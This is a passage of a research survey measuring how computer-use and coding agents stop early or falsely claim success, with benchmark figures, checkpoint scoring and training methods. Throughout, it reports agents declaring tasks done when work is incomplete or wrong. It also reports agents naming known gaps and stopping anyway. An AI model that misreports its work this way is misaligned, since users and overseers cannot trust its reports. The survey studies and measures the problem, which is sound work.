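| False completions as a share of | Qwen3.7-Plus agent | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 64 of 71, or 90% | 118 of 248, or 48% |
| All tasks | 64 of 361, or 18% | 118 of 361, or 33% |
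| Claims of completion | 64 of 331, or 19% | 118 of 214, or 55% |

The weaker agent looks better on the first measure, False DONE/Failed, but much worse on the other two. It failed many more runs, and a large number of those failures ended without a false DONE. It reached the step limit in 147 runs, and 132 of those failed. Anyone comparing agents by False DONE/Failed alone would get the wrong impression of which agent to believe when it reports that a task is complete.

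Kumar and colleagues add that UI-TARS declared failure 142 times, whereas the stronger agent never did. But UI-TARS's claims of completion, declared failures and runs that reached the limit add up to 503, and there were only 361 tasks. Some runs must fall into more than one group, so the 142 can't be read as the number of runs that ended with an admission of failure.

### Why these counts are upper bounds

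A script that uses only the agent's signal and the score can't distinguish an early stop from work that was finished but wrong. The number of false completions is therefore an upper bound on the number of early stops with a claim of success, and the true number may be far lower.

A false completion on an infeasible task belongs to neither type, because an agent can't stop too early when no remaining action would have completed the task. Seven of Kumar and colleagues' 64 cases involved infeasible tasks, which leaves 57 that could be premature terminations.

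Other runs may have succeeded without the evaluator recognizing it. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks, such as finding a sales figure or posting on a forum. In the agent's best setting, the evaluator rejected 114 of the 165 runs, but the reviewers found that 12 of those, about one in ten, had done what the user asked. Common causes were a correct answer in an unexpected format and a successful change that the evaluator missed. OSWorld-Verified has different evaluators, and its maintainers have repaired many of them, so this proportion may not apply there. But at least one of Kumar and colleagues' 71 failures came from a fault in the evaluator's code.

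The count also misses premature terminations in which the agent admits that it has given up. This hardly affects the two desktop counts, because Kumar and colleagues found no declared failures and only about five of Sonnet's 110 failed runs in VLAA-GUI ended without "done". It would matter more for an agent that often reports failure, as the UI-TARS baseline did in the VS Code case. Han and colleagues' figures also have a gap in how they treat partial credit, so their 105 is an upper bound only for the runs they counted as failed.

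### Labels that would separate early stops from wrong work

To separate the two, a reviewer has to compare the state of the computer at the end of each run with what the task required. For each required result, the reviewer would record whether the agent achieved it, attempted it and got it wrong, or left it undone. If the agent left something undone, the reviewer would also record whether it could still have done it from the last screen. The reviewer should mark missing commit actions separately, since those runs were closest to success. Some runs would need two labels, such as one in which the agent edits the wrong column and then doesn't save the file.

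*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), a study of agents that must get information from other participants before acting, uses similar labels. It distinguishes runs in which the agent never obtained the facts it needed, runs in which it had them all but attempted no action, and runs in which it acted incorrectly. These agents don't operate graphical interfaces, but a scheme like this would work for ones that do.

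Among tests of agents that operate software, *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting runs that end with a false claim of completion. Its tasks span phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home. For example, an agent might have to read a verification code on a phone and enter it in a form on a computer. Five systems were tested with a limit of 50 steps, and the best solved 12.5% of the tasks. Of the failed runs, 58.3% ended with a false claim of completion and the rest ran out of steps. For Qwen3.7-Plus the share was 38.1%, compared with 90% for Kumar and colleagues' agent, which uses the same model. The two tests differed in their tasks, the software around the model and the step limit, so the share is not a fixed property of a model.

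Li and colleagues then gave each false completion one label, based on the earliest major error. In 45.1% of cases the result existed but was wrong, for example because a file had the wrong structure. This was the largest group for all five systems. In another 25.7%, the agent had worked on every device but left requirements unmet on at least two of them. The remaining 29.2% covers three groups:

- The agent never attempted a required part of the task.
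- It put the result on the wrong device or in the wrong place.
- It tried to save, send or submit something and stopped without confirming that this had worked.

These labels largely separate early stops from wrong work. Excluding wrong results leaves 54.9% of false completions, or about 32% of all failed runs, as a rough upper limit on premature termination with a claim of success. The true share could be lower, because the 54.9% still includes results in the wrong place and some of the errors spread across devices. It could also be a little higher, because Li and colleagues count a spreadsheet with missing fields as a wrong result, and an agent that had kept working might have filled them in. These tasks are also unusually demanding, and the proportions may differ on a single desktop.

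Of the 102 runs that had really failed, Gan and colleagues' reviewers attributed 13 to a premature answer, meaning that the agent answered before it had the necessary evidence or confirmation, and 8 to an incomplete form or edit. They attributed another 32 to scrolling up and down without progress and only 6 to a wrong value. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report and stopped without running the report. Premature answers and incomplete forms or edits together make up about a fifth of the failures, but this only approximates the share of early stops. A form can be incomplete because the agent ran out of steps, and the reviewers labelled each run by its first serious error, so an early stop that followed another such error would be counted under that error.

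*iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, uses partial-progress scores instead. It labels a failed run that ended before the step limit a "premature stop" if the agent scored at least 0.67 out of 1, and "gave up" if it scored less. The first label suits a run in which GPT-5.4 correctly reported a ride's fare but stopped at the final "Request" button, scoring 0.80. But an agent that booked the wrong ride might score just as well. The threshold is also arbitrary for runs near it. Claude Opus "gave up" with a score of 0.65 after 44 steps, although it too had done much of the work.

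Other studies group early stops with different errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses one label for both stopping too early and not recognizing when to stop, much like Kodandaram and colleagues' termination category. *OSReward* (2026) puts premature termination under reasoning and planning errors, along with repetitive loops and gaps in the agent's knowledge of the software. *LocalLSTC* (2026) has a separate label for stopping, but applies it whenever the agent ends a run without enough evidence of completion, so the label could equally describe an agent that did the wrong work and failed to check it. *MyPCBench* (2026) attributes 354 failures to premature termination, but these are failed scoring items, and a single run can contribute several.

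None of these studies sorts the false completions on OSWorld into runs that stopped early and runs that did the work incorrectly. Kumar and colleagues plan to release the records of their runs, and 64 false completions are few enough to label by hand.

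## Measuring how far through the steps an agent got

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small task to train the people who label agent runs. The agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the presentation under a new name. Suppose one agent never finds the presentation, while another adds and titles the slide but stops without saving. An evaluator that checks only for the new file gives both runs zero.

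The two agents can be told apart with checkpoints, which are intermediate conditions tested to show how far a run has got. With one checkpoint for each of the four parts, the first agent scores 0 out of 4 and the second scores 3, missing only the save. The score alone doesn't show that the second agent stopped prematurely, since an agent that ran out of steps just before saving would also score 3.

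### Key nodes in WebCanvas

Pan and colleagues call their checkpoints key nodes, meaning steps that every successful route through a task has to include. One of their tasks is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, a review site. An agent can start from the site's home page or from a search engine, and it can filter by genre before or after sorting by popularity. Whichever route it takes, it has to reach the page of upcoming films, apply the genre filter and sort the list, so the task has three key nodes.

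The test program checks each key node using the page's address, the control the agent used or the value it entered. Pan and colleagues used the address where they could, because it usually stays the same when the page layout changes. They annotated 542 tasks with 2,439 key nodes, about 4.5 per task. They dropped another 142 tasks because the instructions were ambiguous or the key nodes were hard to define.

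GPT-4 reached 48.8% of the key nodes in the test set but completed only 23.1% of the tasks. If the failed tasks had about as many key nodes as the completed ones, it reached roughly a third of the key nodes in the failed tasks. In a separate sample of 40 tasks, it reached every key node in four tasks and missed exactly one in another six. Pass/fail scoring counts those six the same as the other 30 failures. The agent may not have stopped early in those six, because the missing key node could be a filter it overlooked in the middle of the task.

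### Subgoals in OSWorld-Pro

Wang and colleagues measure progress on long desktop tasks with checkpoints they call subgoals. Their benchmark has 305 tasks and 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. The benchmark includes only tasks in which each subgoal depends on the ones before it. An agent that fails one subgoal therefore can't normally complete the next, so the last completed subgoal shows where the agent got stuck or stopped.

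Annotators then labeled each step in a fixed set of recorded runs. They marked which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels.

To score new models, Wang and colleagues replaced the annotators with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that receives the whole run, including screenshots, in one request. In 94.1% of cases, it agreed with the annotators on whether a subgoal was completed, compared with 95.6% for a second human reviewer. But a task counts as completed only if every feasible subgoal is completed. If GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were independent, it would judge all nine subgoals of a typical task correctly only about 58% of the time. The real figure should be higher because errors probably cluster in a few confusing runs, but small differences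 between models' scores still mean little.

| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.2% | 29.0% |

Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, nearly eight points more than on the new tasks. The new tasks need 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux, so the gap does not measure early stopping.

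The second column shows that Opus 5 left twice as many subgoals undone as GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two failed about the same number of tasks. If the failed tasks were of typical length, Opus 5 missed about 59% of the subgoals in them and GPT-5.6 Sol about 27%, so GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed closer to the end. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge. Wang and colleagues were reassured that it ranked four other models above itself on completed tasks, but the three GPT-5.6 models they tested took the top three places on completed subgoals, so the judge may still favour its own family.

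The human labels show more directly where runs end. Agents completed 65.3% of subgoals, made some progress on another 8.4% without completing them, and never attempted 23.1%. The rest were infeasible or the agent made no progress on them. Agents therefore never started two-thirds of the subgoals they failed to complete, and because the subgoals are sequential, these mostly come at the end of a task.

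Some of those agents must have run out of steps or met an infeasible subgoal that blocked everything after it. But termination actions make up 1.3% of all actions and the runs average 55 steps, or about seven termination actions for every ten runs, so agents seem to have ended most of these runs themselves. Wang and colleagues don't match the endings to the unattempted subgoals, but their labels would let a researcher check whether the next subgoal was feasible in each run that the agent ended.

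The automatic judge would be less useful for that check because it is much worse at recognizing infeasible subgoals than completed ones. It marks 5.1% of subgoals as infeasible, while the annotators marked 15.3%, so it would mistake some justified stops for premature ones.

Wang and colleagues also count the steps an agent spends on a feasible subgoal that it never completes. The average is 8.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.5 for Opus 5 and 28.7 for Claude Sonnet 5. They treat a lower number as more efficient, but a low number can also mean that the agent gave up too early. The agent that pressed Page Down once and gave up on finding Arabic in VS Code would have a very low number.

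### Detours and loops in GraceBench

Two runs can reach the same checkpoints in very different ways. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduce GraceBench, a phone benchmark that records what happens between checkpoints. They mapped the screens of ten apps and the actions that lead from one screen to another, then marked the part of the map that leads to each task's goal. GraceBench measures the share of required transitions an agent completes, how often it leaves the marked part, how much of the run it spends in loops, and how well it recovers.

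These measures help distinguish an early stop from other failures. The Spotify baseline took a direct route and then stopped, so it would show partial completion with no detours or loops. Across 3,718 runs by 11 models, about 65% of failed runs contained a loop. At most about 35% of the failures could therefore have looked like the Spotify run, and the true share is lower because some of those runs left the path. GraceBench's step measures can't narrow this down further because they exclude the agent's completion signal. Detours and loops were also common in successful runs, 51% of which contained at least one.

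GraceBench also shows how checkpoints can penalize successful runs. With short instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 63.9% of tasks but completed an average of 62.6% of the required transitions. Some successful runs must therefore have skipped transitions that the map marked as required.

### Scoring the two Spotify runs

The Spotify runs in *InfiniteWeb* (Zhang et al.) have no published checkpoints, but five plausible ones are enough to compare three ways of scoring the runs.

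| | 4-step run | 13-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software store open | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Search results for Spotify on screen | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Spotify's entry open | No | Yes, at step 4 |
| 4. Install clicked and password accepted | No | Yes, by step 7 |
| 5. Spotify installed | No | Yes, by step 13 |
| **Pass/fail** | 0 | 1 |
| **Share of checkpoints** | 2 of 5, or 40% | 5 of 5, or 100% |
| **Last checkpoint reached** | 2, search results | 5, installed |

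An agent that clicked Install and stopped at the password prompt would fail the task but pass 60% of the checkpoints. One that never opened the store would also fail, but would pass none of them.

The percentage depends on how finely someone divides the task. If clicking Install and entering the password were separate checkpoints, the 4-step run's score would drop from 40% to 33%, even though the agent did the same things and Spotify still wasn't installed. The last checkpoint reached is more informative because it shows where the agent stopped. That checkpoint, the agent's own "done" and the eleven unused steps together identify the run as a premature termination.

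The list also works only if the agent uses the store. An agent that installed Spotify with a terminal command would satisfy only the fifth checkpoint. It would pass the task with a checkpoint score of 20%, half that of the run that failed. By Pan and colleagues' definition, only the fifth checkpoint is a key node, because the other four are specific to one route. Epoch AI found that an agent can solve about 15% of OSWorld tasks with the terminal alone.

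A researcher can also score checkpoints after every step. Gan and colleagues define progress after step t as

P(t) = (subgoals verified after step t) / (all subgoals in the task)

P(t) can fall, for example when an agent overwrites a correct entry, so they also record the highest value reached. If P(t) reaches 1 and the agent continues, the number of extra actions measures overdue termination. They examined 40 failed runs in which GPT-5.5 used up its 25 steps. The highest progress in each run averaged 56.2%, and most runs were well short of completion. None reached 100%, so none had finished the task and failed to stop.

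### A simple model of stopping at each step

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to stop too soon. As an illustration, suppose that at every step before the last there is the same probability h that the agent wrongly ends the run. To reach the last of n steps, it has to avoid doing so n − 1 times, which has probability

(1 − h)^(n − 1)

With h = 0.03, the agent reaches the last step 91% of the time in a 4-step task, 69% in a 13-step task, and 22% in a 50-step task. To reach the last step of the 50-step task 90% of the time, it would need an h of about 0.002. These figures account only for wrong stops, and the agent also has to do everything else correctly.

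*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to failures of every kind and measures task length by how long a person would take. If the risk of failure is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord has since abandoned the assumption of constant risk and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

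A constant h is especially unrealistic for stopping, because some screens look more like an ending than others. An agent is unlikely to declare success while typing a password, and more likely to do so at a page of search results or a completed form, where something the user asked for is visible. The risk should therefore be concentrated at a few points in the task and differ between tasks, which makes it hard to measure.

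Suppose an agent has an h of 0.01 on half its tasks and 0.10 on the other half. At the first step, the average risk is 5.5%. After 20 steps, the agent has stopped on most of the risky tasks, so the average risk among the remaining runs is only 2.2%. The risk appears to fall during a task, even though it is constant within each one. Zhao proves more generally that when the curves researchers usually fit to success against task length suggest a falling risk, the risk within each task could still be constant or rising.

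The better approach is to estimate the risk from step-by-step records:

h_t = (runs that wrongly stop at step t) / (runs still going at step t with feasible work left)

If 80 runs are still going at step 10 with work left to do, and the agent ends four of them there, h_10 is 5%. The probability of reaching step n is then (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)...(1 − h_(n−1)). The calculation excludes a run once its task is complete, because otherwise a correct stop would count as a premature one. The estimate therefore needs a measure like P(t) and can't rely on the agent's "done" signals alone.

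Runs that reach the step limit need separate treatment. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies when agents make a claim that ends an episode, treats runs that reach step 20 without such a claim as censored. These runs count as ongoing up to that step and contribute nothing afterwards. A regression gives each step its own baseline risk of an episode-ending claim and estimates how that risk varies with the model and other conditions. The method assumes that the censored runs would have continued much like the rest if they had not been cut off. This is doubtful for computer-use agents, since many runs that reach the limit are stuck in a loop.

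Step numbers are also hard to compare between tasks, because step 10 may be the end of one task and the beginning of another. Estimating the risk after each checkpoint would partly solve this. Repeating each task several times would help show whether the risk comes from the task itself or from the point the agent has reached in it.

Even then, results from short tasks may not carry over to long ones. Zhao tested two open models on tasks with steps that a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Those tasks didn't involve a graphical interface, and the errors were wrong answers, not early stops. But an agent's risk of stopping at step 3 could also depend on how much work is left.

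### When the evaluator is wrong

All these measures depend on correctly judging whether the task was complete. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* tests such judgments by auditing 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed.

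The audit found 23 wrong verdicts (15.3%). In 16 cases, the agent had done the task and the evaluator rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was broken. Among the 57 runs from OSWorld-Verified, ten verdicts were wrong (17.5%), eight of them because the evaluator rejected a valid solution.

The rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the labeller. Of the 122 failures it confirmed, the audit gave eight its broad label for premature stopping, half as many as the correct runs wrongly marked as failures.

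When an agent finishes a task and reports success but the evaluator wrongly rejects the result, the log looks the same as that of an agent that stopped too soon. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the evaluator recorded a failure.

These errors are likely to be concentrated among the apparent false completions, because an agent that has finished a task usually says so. Suppose the evaluator marks 100 runs as failures, 60 of which ended with a claim of success, and is wrong about 11 of the 100, close to the audit's rate. All 11 are probably among the 60, so about 18% of the apparent false completions would be correct stops.

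Checkpoints don't remove the problem if the last one uses the same faulty test. A run that completed every step would then pass all but the last checkpoint, just like a run that missed the commit action, so runs that fail only the last checkpoint are the ones most worth checking by hand.

Broken tasks cause a similar confusion. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. An agent would have been right to give up after looking for it.

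An agent can also find the answer but fail to submit it in the required format. Gan and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.5 had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It had the answer by step 4 but then issued several badly formed final actions, and the benchmark recorded an execution error.

A second judge can help find runs that the official evaluator scored wrongly. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one that disagreed with the official verdict on 81 of 814 recorded runs. In a separate test on OSWorld, it accepted 28 runs that the official evaluator had failed, and the evaluator was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

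Evaluators can also be too lenient. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld tasks, including some lax checks. An agent that stops early on a task with a lax check may still pass. The audit and Gan and colleagues' review covered only runs marked as failures, so neither could find these early stops.

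## Whether stronger models still stop early on longer work

The model that stopped at the Spotify search results, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is small by current standards. On Yutori's OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, it scored 27.4% in July 2025 with a limit of 100 steps, and OpenCUA-7B scored 26.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% about a year later. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed scored 90.2%, though it can run code as well as operate the screen.

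Stronger models also gain more from a larger step budget. Increasing the limit from 15 to 100 steps raised UI-TARS's score by 2.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 20, from 42.9% to 62.9%. Claude had evidently been running out of steps on tasks it could do, while UI-TARS's failures mostly had some other cause.

Kumar and colleagues found that UI-TARS falsely claimed success on about a third of all tasks. A model that scores 86% fails only about one task in seven, so it can falsely claim success on at most that share. Strong models fail few short tasks, which leaves little evidence of whether they still stop early. They fail many more of the longer tasks, so those provide more evidence.

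### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWORLD 2.0*, a set of 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for a task in the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 per task in the original.

In one workflow, the agent has to file a travel reimbursement claim. It reads the guidelines, collects receipts from an email account, matches them to bank charges and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive while it is working and change what the claim should contain.

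The evaluator checks the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, and the strict score counts only workflows that pass all of them. At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a strict score of 20.6%, although it scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

Scores have risen since then, as these results from Steel's leaderboard show.

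| Model | Partial score | Strict score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors, at launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, on the tasks that run offline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

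The exact order is unreliable because the task sets and grading differ. Still, strict scores have clearly risen, but even at the best score in the table, more than half of the workflows have something missing or wrong.

Some agents needed more steps, while others used few of those available. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), raising the limit from 150 to 500 steps increased Claude Opus 4.7's partial score from 20.3% to 49.1%, but GPT-5.5's only from 46.7% to 49.5%. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, which let GPT-5.5 issue several actions per step while Opus 4.7 issued one at a time.

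GPT-5.5 used an average of 95 of the 500 steps allowed, so at most 20 of its 108 runs can have reached the limit. Since it completed 14 workflows, at least 74 of its 94 failed runs ended before the limit. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8, which also issued several actions per step, gives at least 64 of about 86 failed runs. These include runs that did the wrong work, declared failure or ended in an error, so not all of them were early stops. But most failed runs ended with steps remaining, so a shortage of steps was not the main reason these two models failed.

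A short run is also weak evidence of an early stop, because a stronger model can score higher in less time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached its 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes to reach 65.7%.

XLANG Lab attributes most failures to agents that lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, guess when they should ask the user, or skip verification. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of the activity of the agents it analysed. Some of these failures can be seen as both stopping early and finishing the wrong work. For example, an agent that submits the reimbursement claim without reading the new email has submitted a wrong claim and ended the run before making a required correction.

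### Personal errands in MyPCBench

*MyPCBench* has shorter tasks than OSWorld 2.0, averaging 44 to 69 steps depending on the model, and it labels early stops directly. It tests agents as personal assistants on a Linux desktop filled with the records of one fictional person, Michael Scott, the office manager in the American sitcom *The Office*. The records include 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 679 calendar events, spread across 17 imitation web services. They are consistent with one another, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in his bookings, bank account, calendar and messages.

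The 184 tasks are based on requests from users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Each task has 3 to 13 scoring items (1,191 in total), and a Gemini model judges every item from the record of the run. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models tested, satisfied every item on 55.4% of the tasks.

*MyPCBench* sorts failed items into five groups:

- The agent signalled completion before satisfying the remaining items (354).
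- It never opened an application that the task required (323).
- It gave up at an error, a slow page or a pop-up window (129).
- It started a document but did not save or export it (47).
- It invented personal data that it should have looked up (31).

The 354 early stops are 40% of these 884 labelled items, but closer to 10% of all failures. The six models' average scores on 1,191 items each imply roughly 3,600 failures out of 7,146 judgements. Qwen 3.5 9B accounts for about 1,100 of these failures, mostly because it issued malformed commands that left little to classify. Even without that model, the labels cover only about a third of the failures. The 10% is an estimate because the scores give some items more weight than others.

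But the first group leaves out many runs that fit the definition of premature termination. In one run that skipped an application, GPT-5.5 worked in nine others but never opened the restaurant booking service to make the reservation the user wanted. An agent that leaves a spreadsheet unsaved has stopped before the commit action, and one that quits at a pop-up window has usually given up on a feasible task. Only the 31 items with invented data clearly fall outside the definition.

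The paper concludes that GPT models stop too early because they account for 235 of the 354 labeled items, while the two Claude models account for only 66. But the GPT models also failed more items overall, so they had more chances to receive the label. Dividing the counts by the estimated number of failed items adjusts for this.

| Model | Items labelled as early stops | Failed items (estimate) | Share |
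|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 130 | 610 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 550 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 410 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 220 | 13% |

By this measure, the GPT models' failures were about twice as likely to carry the label, while the ratio in the raw counts was three and a half. The smaller difference between the two Claude models could easily be noise, since there was only one run per task and a single judge.

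The tools may explain part of the gap between the families. All the agents could use both a terminal and the screen, but terminal commands made up 52% of GPT-5.5's actions and 24% of Opus's. An agent with a terminal can read an answer from a database and stop without making the on-screen change the user asked for. The researchers therefore gave the GPT models an extra instruction to carry out the requested work in the visible applications. In a preliminary run without this instruction, GPT-5.5 scored about 24 points lower than it did with no terminal.

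The instructions for every model also included a warning against signalling completion before finishing the task and checking the result. The 354 early stops happened despite that warning. The warning may have prevented others, but the study did not run the agents without it for comparison.

### Why incomplete work is a small share of failures

*CUAWRIGHT* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted failures on OSWorld 2.0 by cause and found few cases of incomplete work. Its agent works mainly through terminal commands and uses screenshots and the mouse only when needed. On 105 of the 108 workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol left part of the task incomplete in 7.6% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 5.8%.

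Other errors were more common. GPT-5.5 misread the task in 19.4% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol produced output that looked right but was not precise enough in 19.0%, and put the right content in the wrong place in 10.5%.

These figures seem to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that 90% of their agent's failures ended in a false completion. One reason for the gap is that Kumar and colleagues' percentage is a share of failures, while Lu and colleagues' appear to be shares of nearly all the tasks. Only then do Lu and colleagues' percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6% would then be 8 of 105 tasks. It failed 76 of those tasks, so incomplete work would explain about 11% of its failures. For GPT-5.5 the figure would be about 8%.

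The larger reason is that Lu and colleagues categorize failures by what went wrong during the run, not by whether the agent falsely claimed success at the end. An agent can therefore claim success in nearly all of its failed runs even if incomplete work causes only a tenth of them.

Sorting failures by cause can also undercount early stops, so their true share may be higher than 11%. The agent that opened the Menards rebate form and reported success had misunderstood what the user wanted, and a reviewer could reasonably classify that run as a misread task rather than an early stop.

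The software around the model probably matters as well. An agent that edits a file with a command does not need to remember to click Save. In one published set of instructions, Lu and colleagues also tell a restricted version of their agent to reopen saved files and reload web pages before submitting. With their software, GPT-5.5 achieved a strict score of 25.7%, compared with 13.9% in the official result, so the model was capable of more than its launch score indicated. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from fewer early stops.

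In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar split on ParaGUIBench, their set of 233 desktop tasks. In their own system, GPT-5.4 divides each task among up to five copies of Seed-1.8, a ByteDance model. The system failed 125 tasks and wrongly reported success on 111 of them (89%). The researchers judged a premature claim of success to be the main cause of only 19 failures (15%). They attributed 59 to errors by a copy of Seed-1.8, such as misreading a value or clicking in the wrong place, and 33 to GPT-5.4 dividing the work badly or combining the results incorrectly.

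Yu and colleagues also ran Seed-1.8 alone. It averaged 36.6 steps on the tasks it failed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 80.1 on its own failures. When they inspected the runs, they found that most of Seed-1.8's early endings were "done" actions with a wrong answer, and few were admissions of failure. They describe this as stopping with high confidence, though they infer that confidence from the model's choice of action rather than from a measured probability.

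Seed-1.8 took almost the same number of steps whether it succeeded or failed, so the length of a run could not be used to identify wrong answers. Claude worked about twice as long but still solved only 33.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.9% for Seed-1.8.

Coding agents also stop with time to spare, even though they have no graphical interface to misread. In *MULTI-STEP SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models chains of programming requests, with two to four hours for each. In 52% of failed requests, the agent reported the work as complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named a specific gap and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left, and it gave the time limit as its reason in only 3%. Passing and failing attempts at the same request lasted about equally long, so working less does not by itself explain the failures. In the runs the researchers describe, successful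 agents more often compared their work with an independent reference, while failing ones relied on tests that reflected their own misunderstanding. Stronger models gave more reliable reports. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported completion and named no shortcoming, the work failed 26% of the time, compared with 82% for Grok 4.7.

### Capability and length

Longer tasks are harder to complete for every model in these studies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had strict scores of 20% to 24% on OSWorld 2.0 workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and neither completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

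Much of this decline would occur even if agents never stopped early, because small risks of other errors also add up over a long task. A falling strict score is therefore weak evidence about when agents stop.

Partial scores are more informative, because adding requirements does not automatically lower them. On *MyPCBench*, Claude Opus 4.6's partial score fell from 87.4% on tasks that need one application to 67.9% on tasks that need seven or more, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.3% to 19.5%. Stopping after the first few parts of a task would produce a steep drop like GPT-5.5's, and GPT-5.5 also had more items labelled as early stops. But tasks with more applications also differ in other ways, and a model that gets confused by them would show the same pattern. A clearer test would give each model short and long versions of the same task and label how every run ends.

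Stronger agents falsely claim completion less often because they fail less often. They don't clearly report their remaining failures more honestly, since Kumar and colleagues' stronger agent claimed success in a larger share of its failures than UI-TARS did. The work left undone has changed more noticeably. UI-TARS stopped two clicks before the Install button, whereas GPT-5.5 worked through nine applications and missed the tenth.

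A strong model's record on short tasks is a poor guide to whether its reports of success on long tasks are true. If Claude Opus 4.8 claimed success at the end of every run, it would be right about five times in six on OSWorld-Verified and about one time in five on OSWorld 2.0.

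## Training agents to finish

Before training, the model stopped at the Spotify search results in Ubuntu's software store, but after training it completed the installation. Zhang and colleagues had trained it on generated websites, not in the software store, so whatever made it continue to the Install button must have transferred from web tasks such as buying a product or booking a room.

Training can reward an agent for completing part of a task as well as for finishing it. Partial rewards give a weak agent something to learn from, but they can also reinforce the habit of stopping partway.

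### Websites made for practice

An agent that learns by trial and error needs software it can use thousands of times from the same starting point, and a program that scores each attempt. Researchers have mostly built these environments by hand, and OSWorld's 369 tasks took about 1,800 hours of work. InfiniteWeb, a system by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to write the websites, tasks and scoring programs for about $1.93 per site.

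InfiniteWeb builds a website from a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and a screenshot that sets the visual style. Both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A language model, GPT-5, writes 8 to 10 tasks for the site, then derives everything else from them. If the tasks involve shopping, the site needs products, a cart, orders and a function that adds a product to the cart. Every page uses the same functions and data formats. When a model writes pages separately, these tend to differ, so an item the agent adds on one page might never reach the checkout on another.

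The model then writes the site's code and a test for each task. InfiniteWeb runs the tests and sends any failures back to the model to fix, up to eight times. On one industrial equipment site, nine of the ten tests passed at the first attempt. The tenth failed because the function for requesting a product demonstration returned nothing, and the model corrected it. Most sites needed one to three rounds, and 1.5% still had a fault after eight rounds.

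Nearly every task in this training is feasible. For example, if a task asks for a product under $50, the generated catalogue contains one. Giving up is therefore almost always a mistake, which should encourage the agent to persist, but the agent gets little practice in recognizing impossible tasks.

The instructions for writing tasks tell the model to leave out steps that only verify something, so the training has no obvious reward for checking finished work. But the trained model waited for the Spotify installation to finish and verified it.

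### Partial credit for a newsletter subscription

The generated sites keep their data, such as the contents of a cart, in the browser's built-in storage, where a scoring program can read it. InfiniteWeb also adds markers to the site's code that record when a particular function runs. For a task like finding and buying a product, the markers might record that the agent submitted a search, viewed the product, added it to the cart and completed the checkout.

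Zhang and colleagues show the evaluator for one task, which is to subscribe to a restaurant's newsletter with weekly specials. The evaluator adds up the weights of three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | What has to be true | Weight |
|---|---|---|
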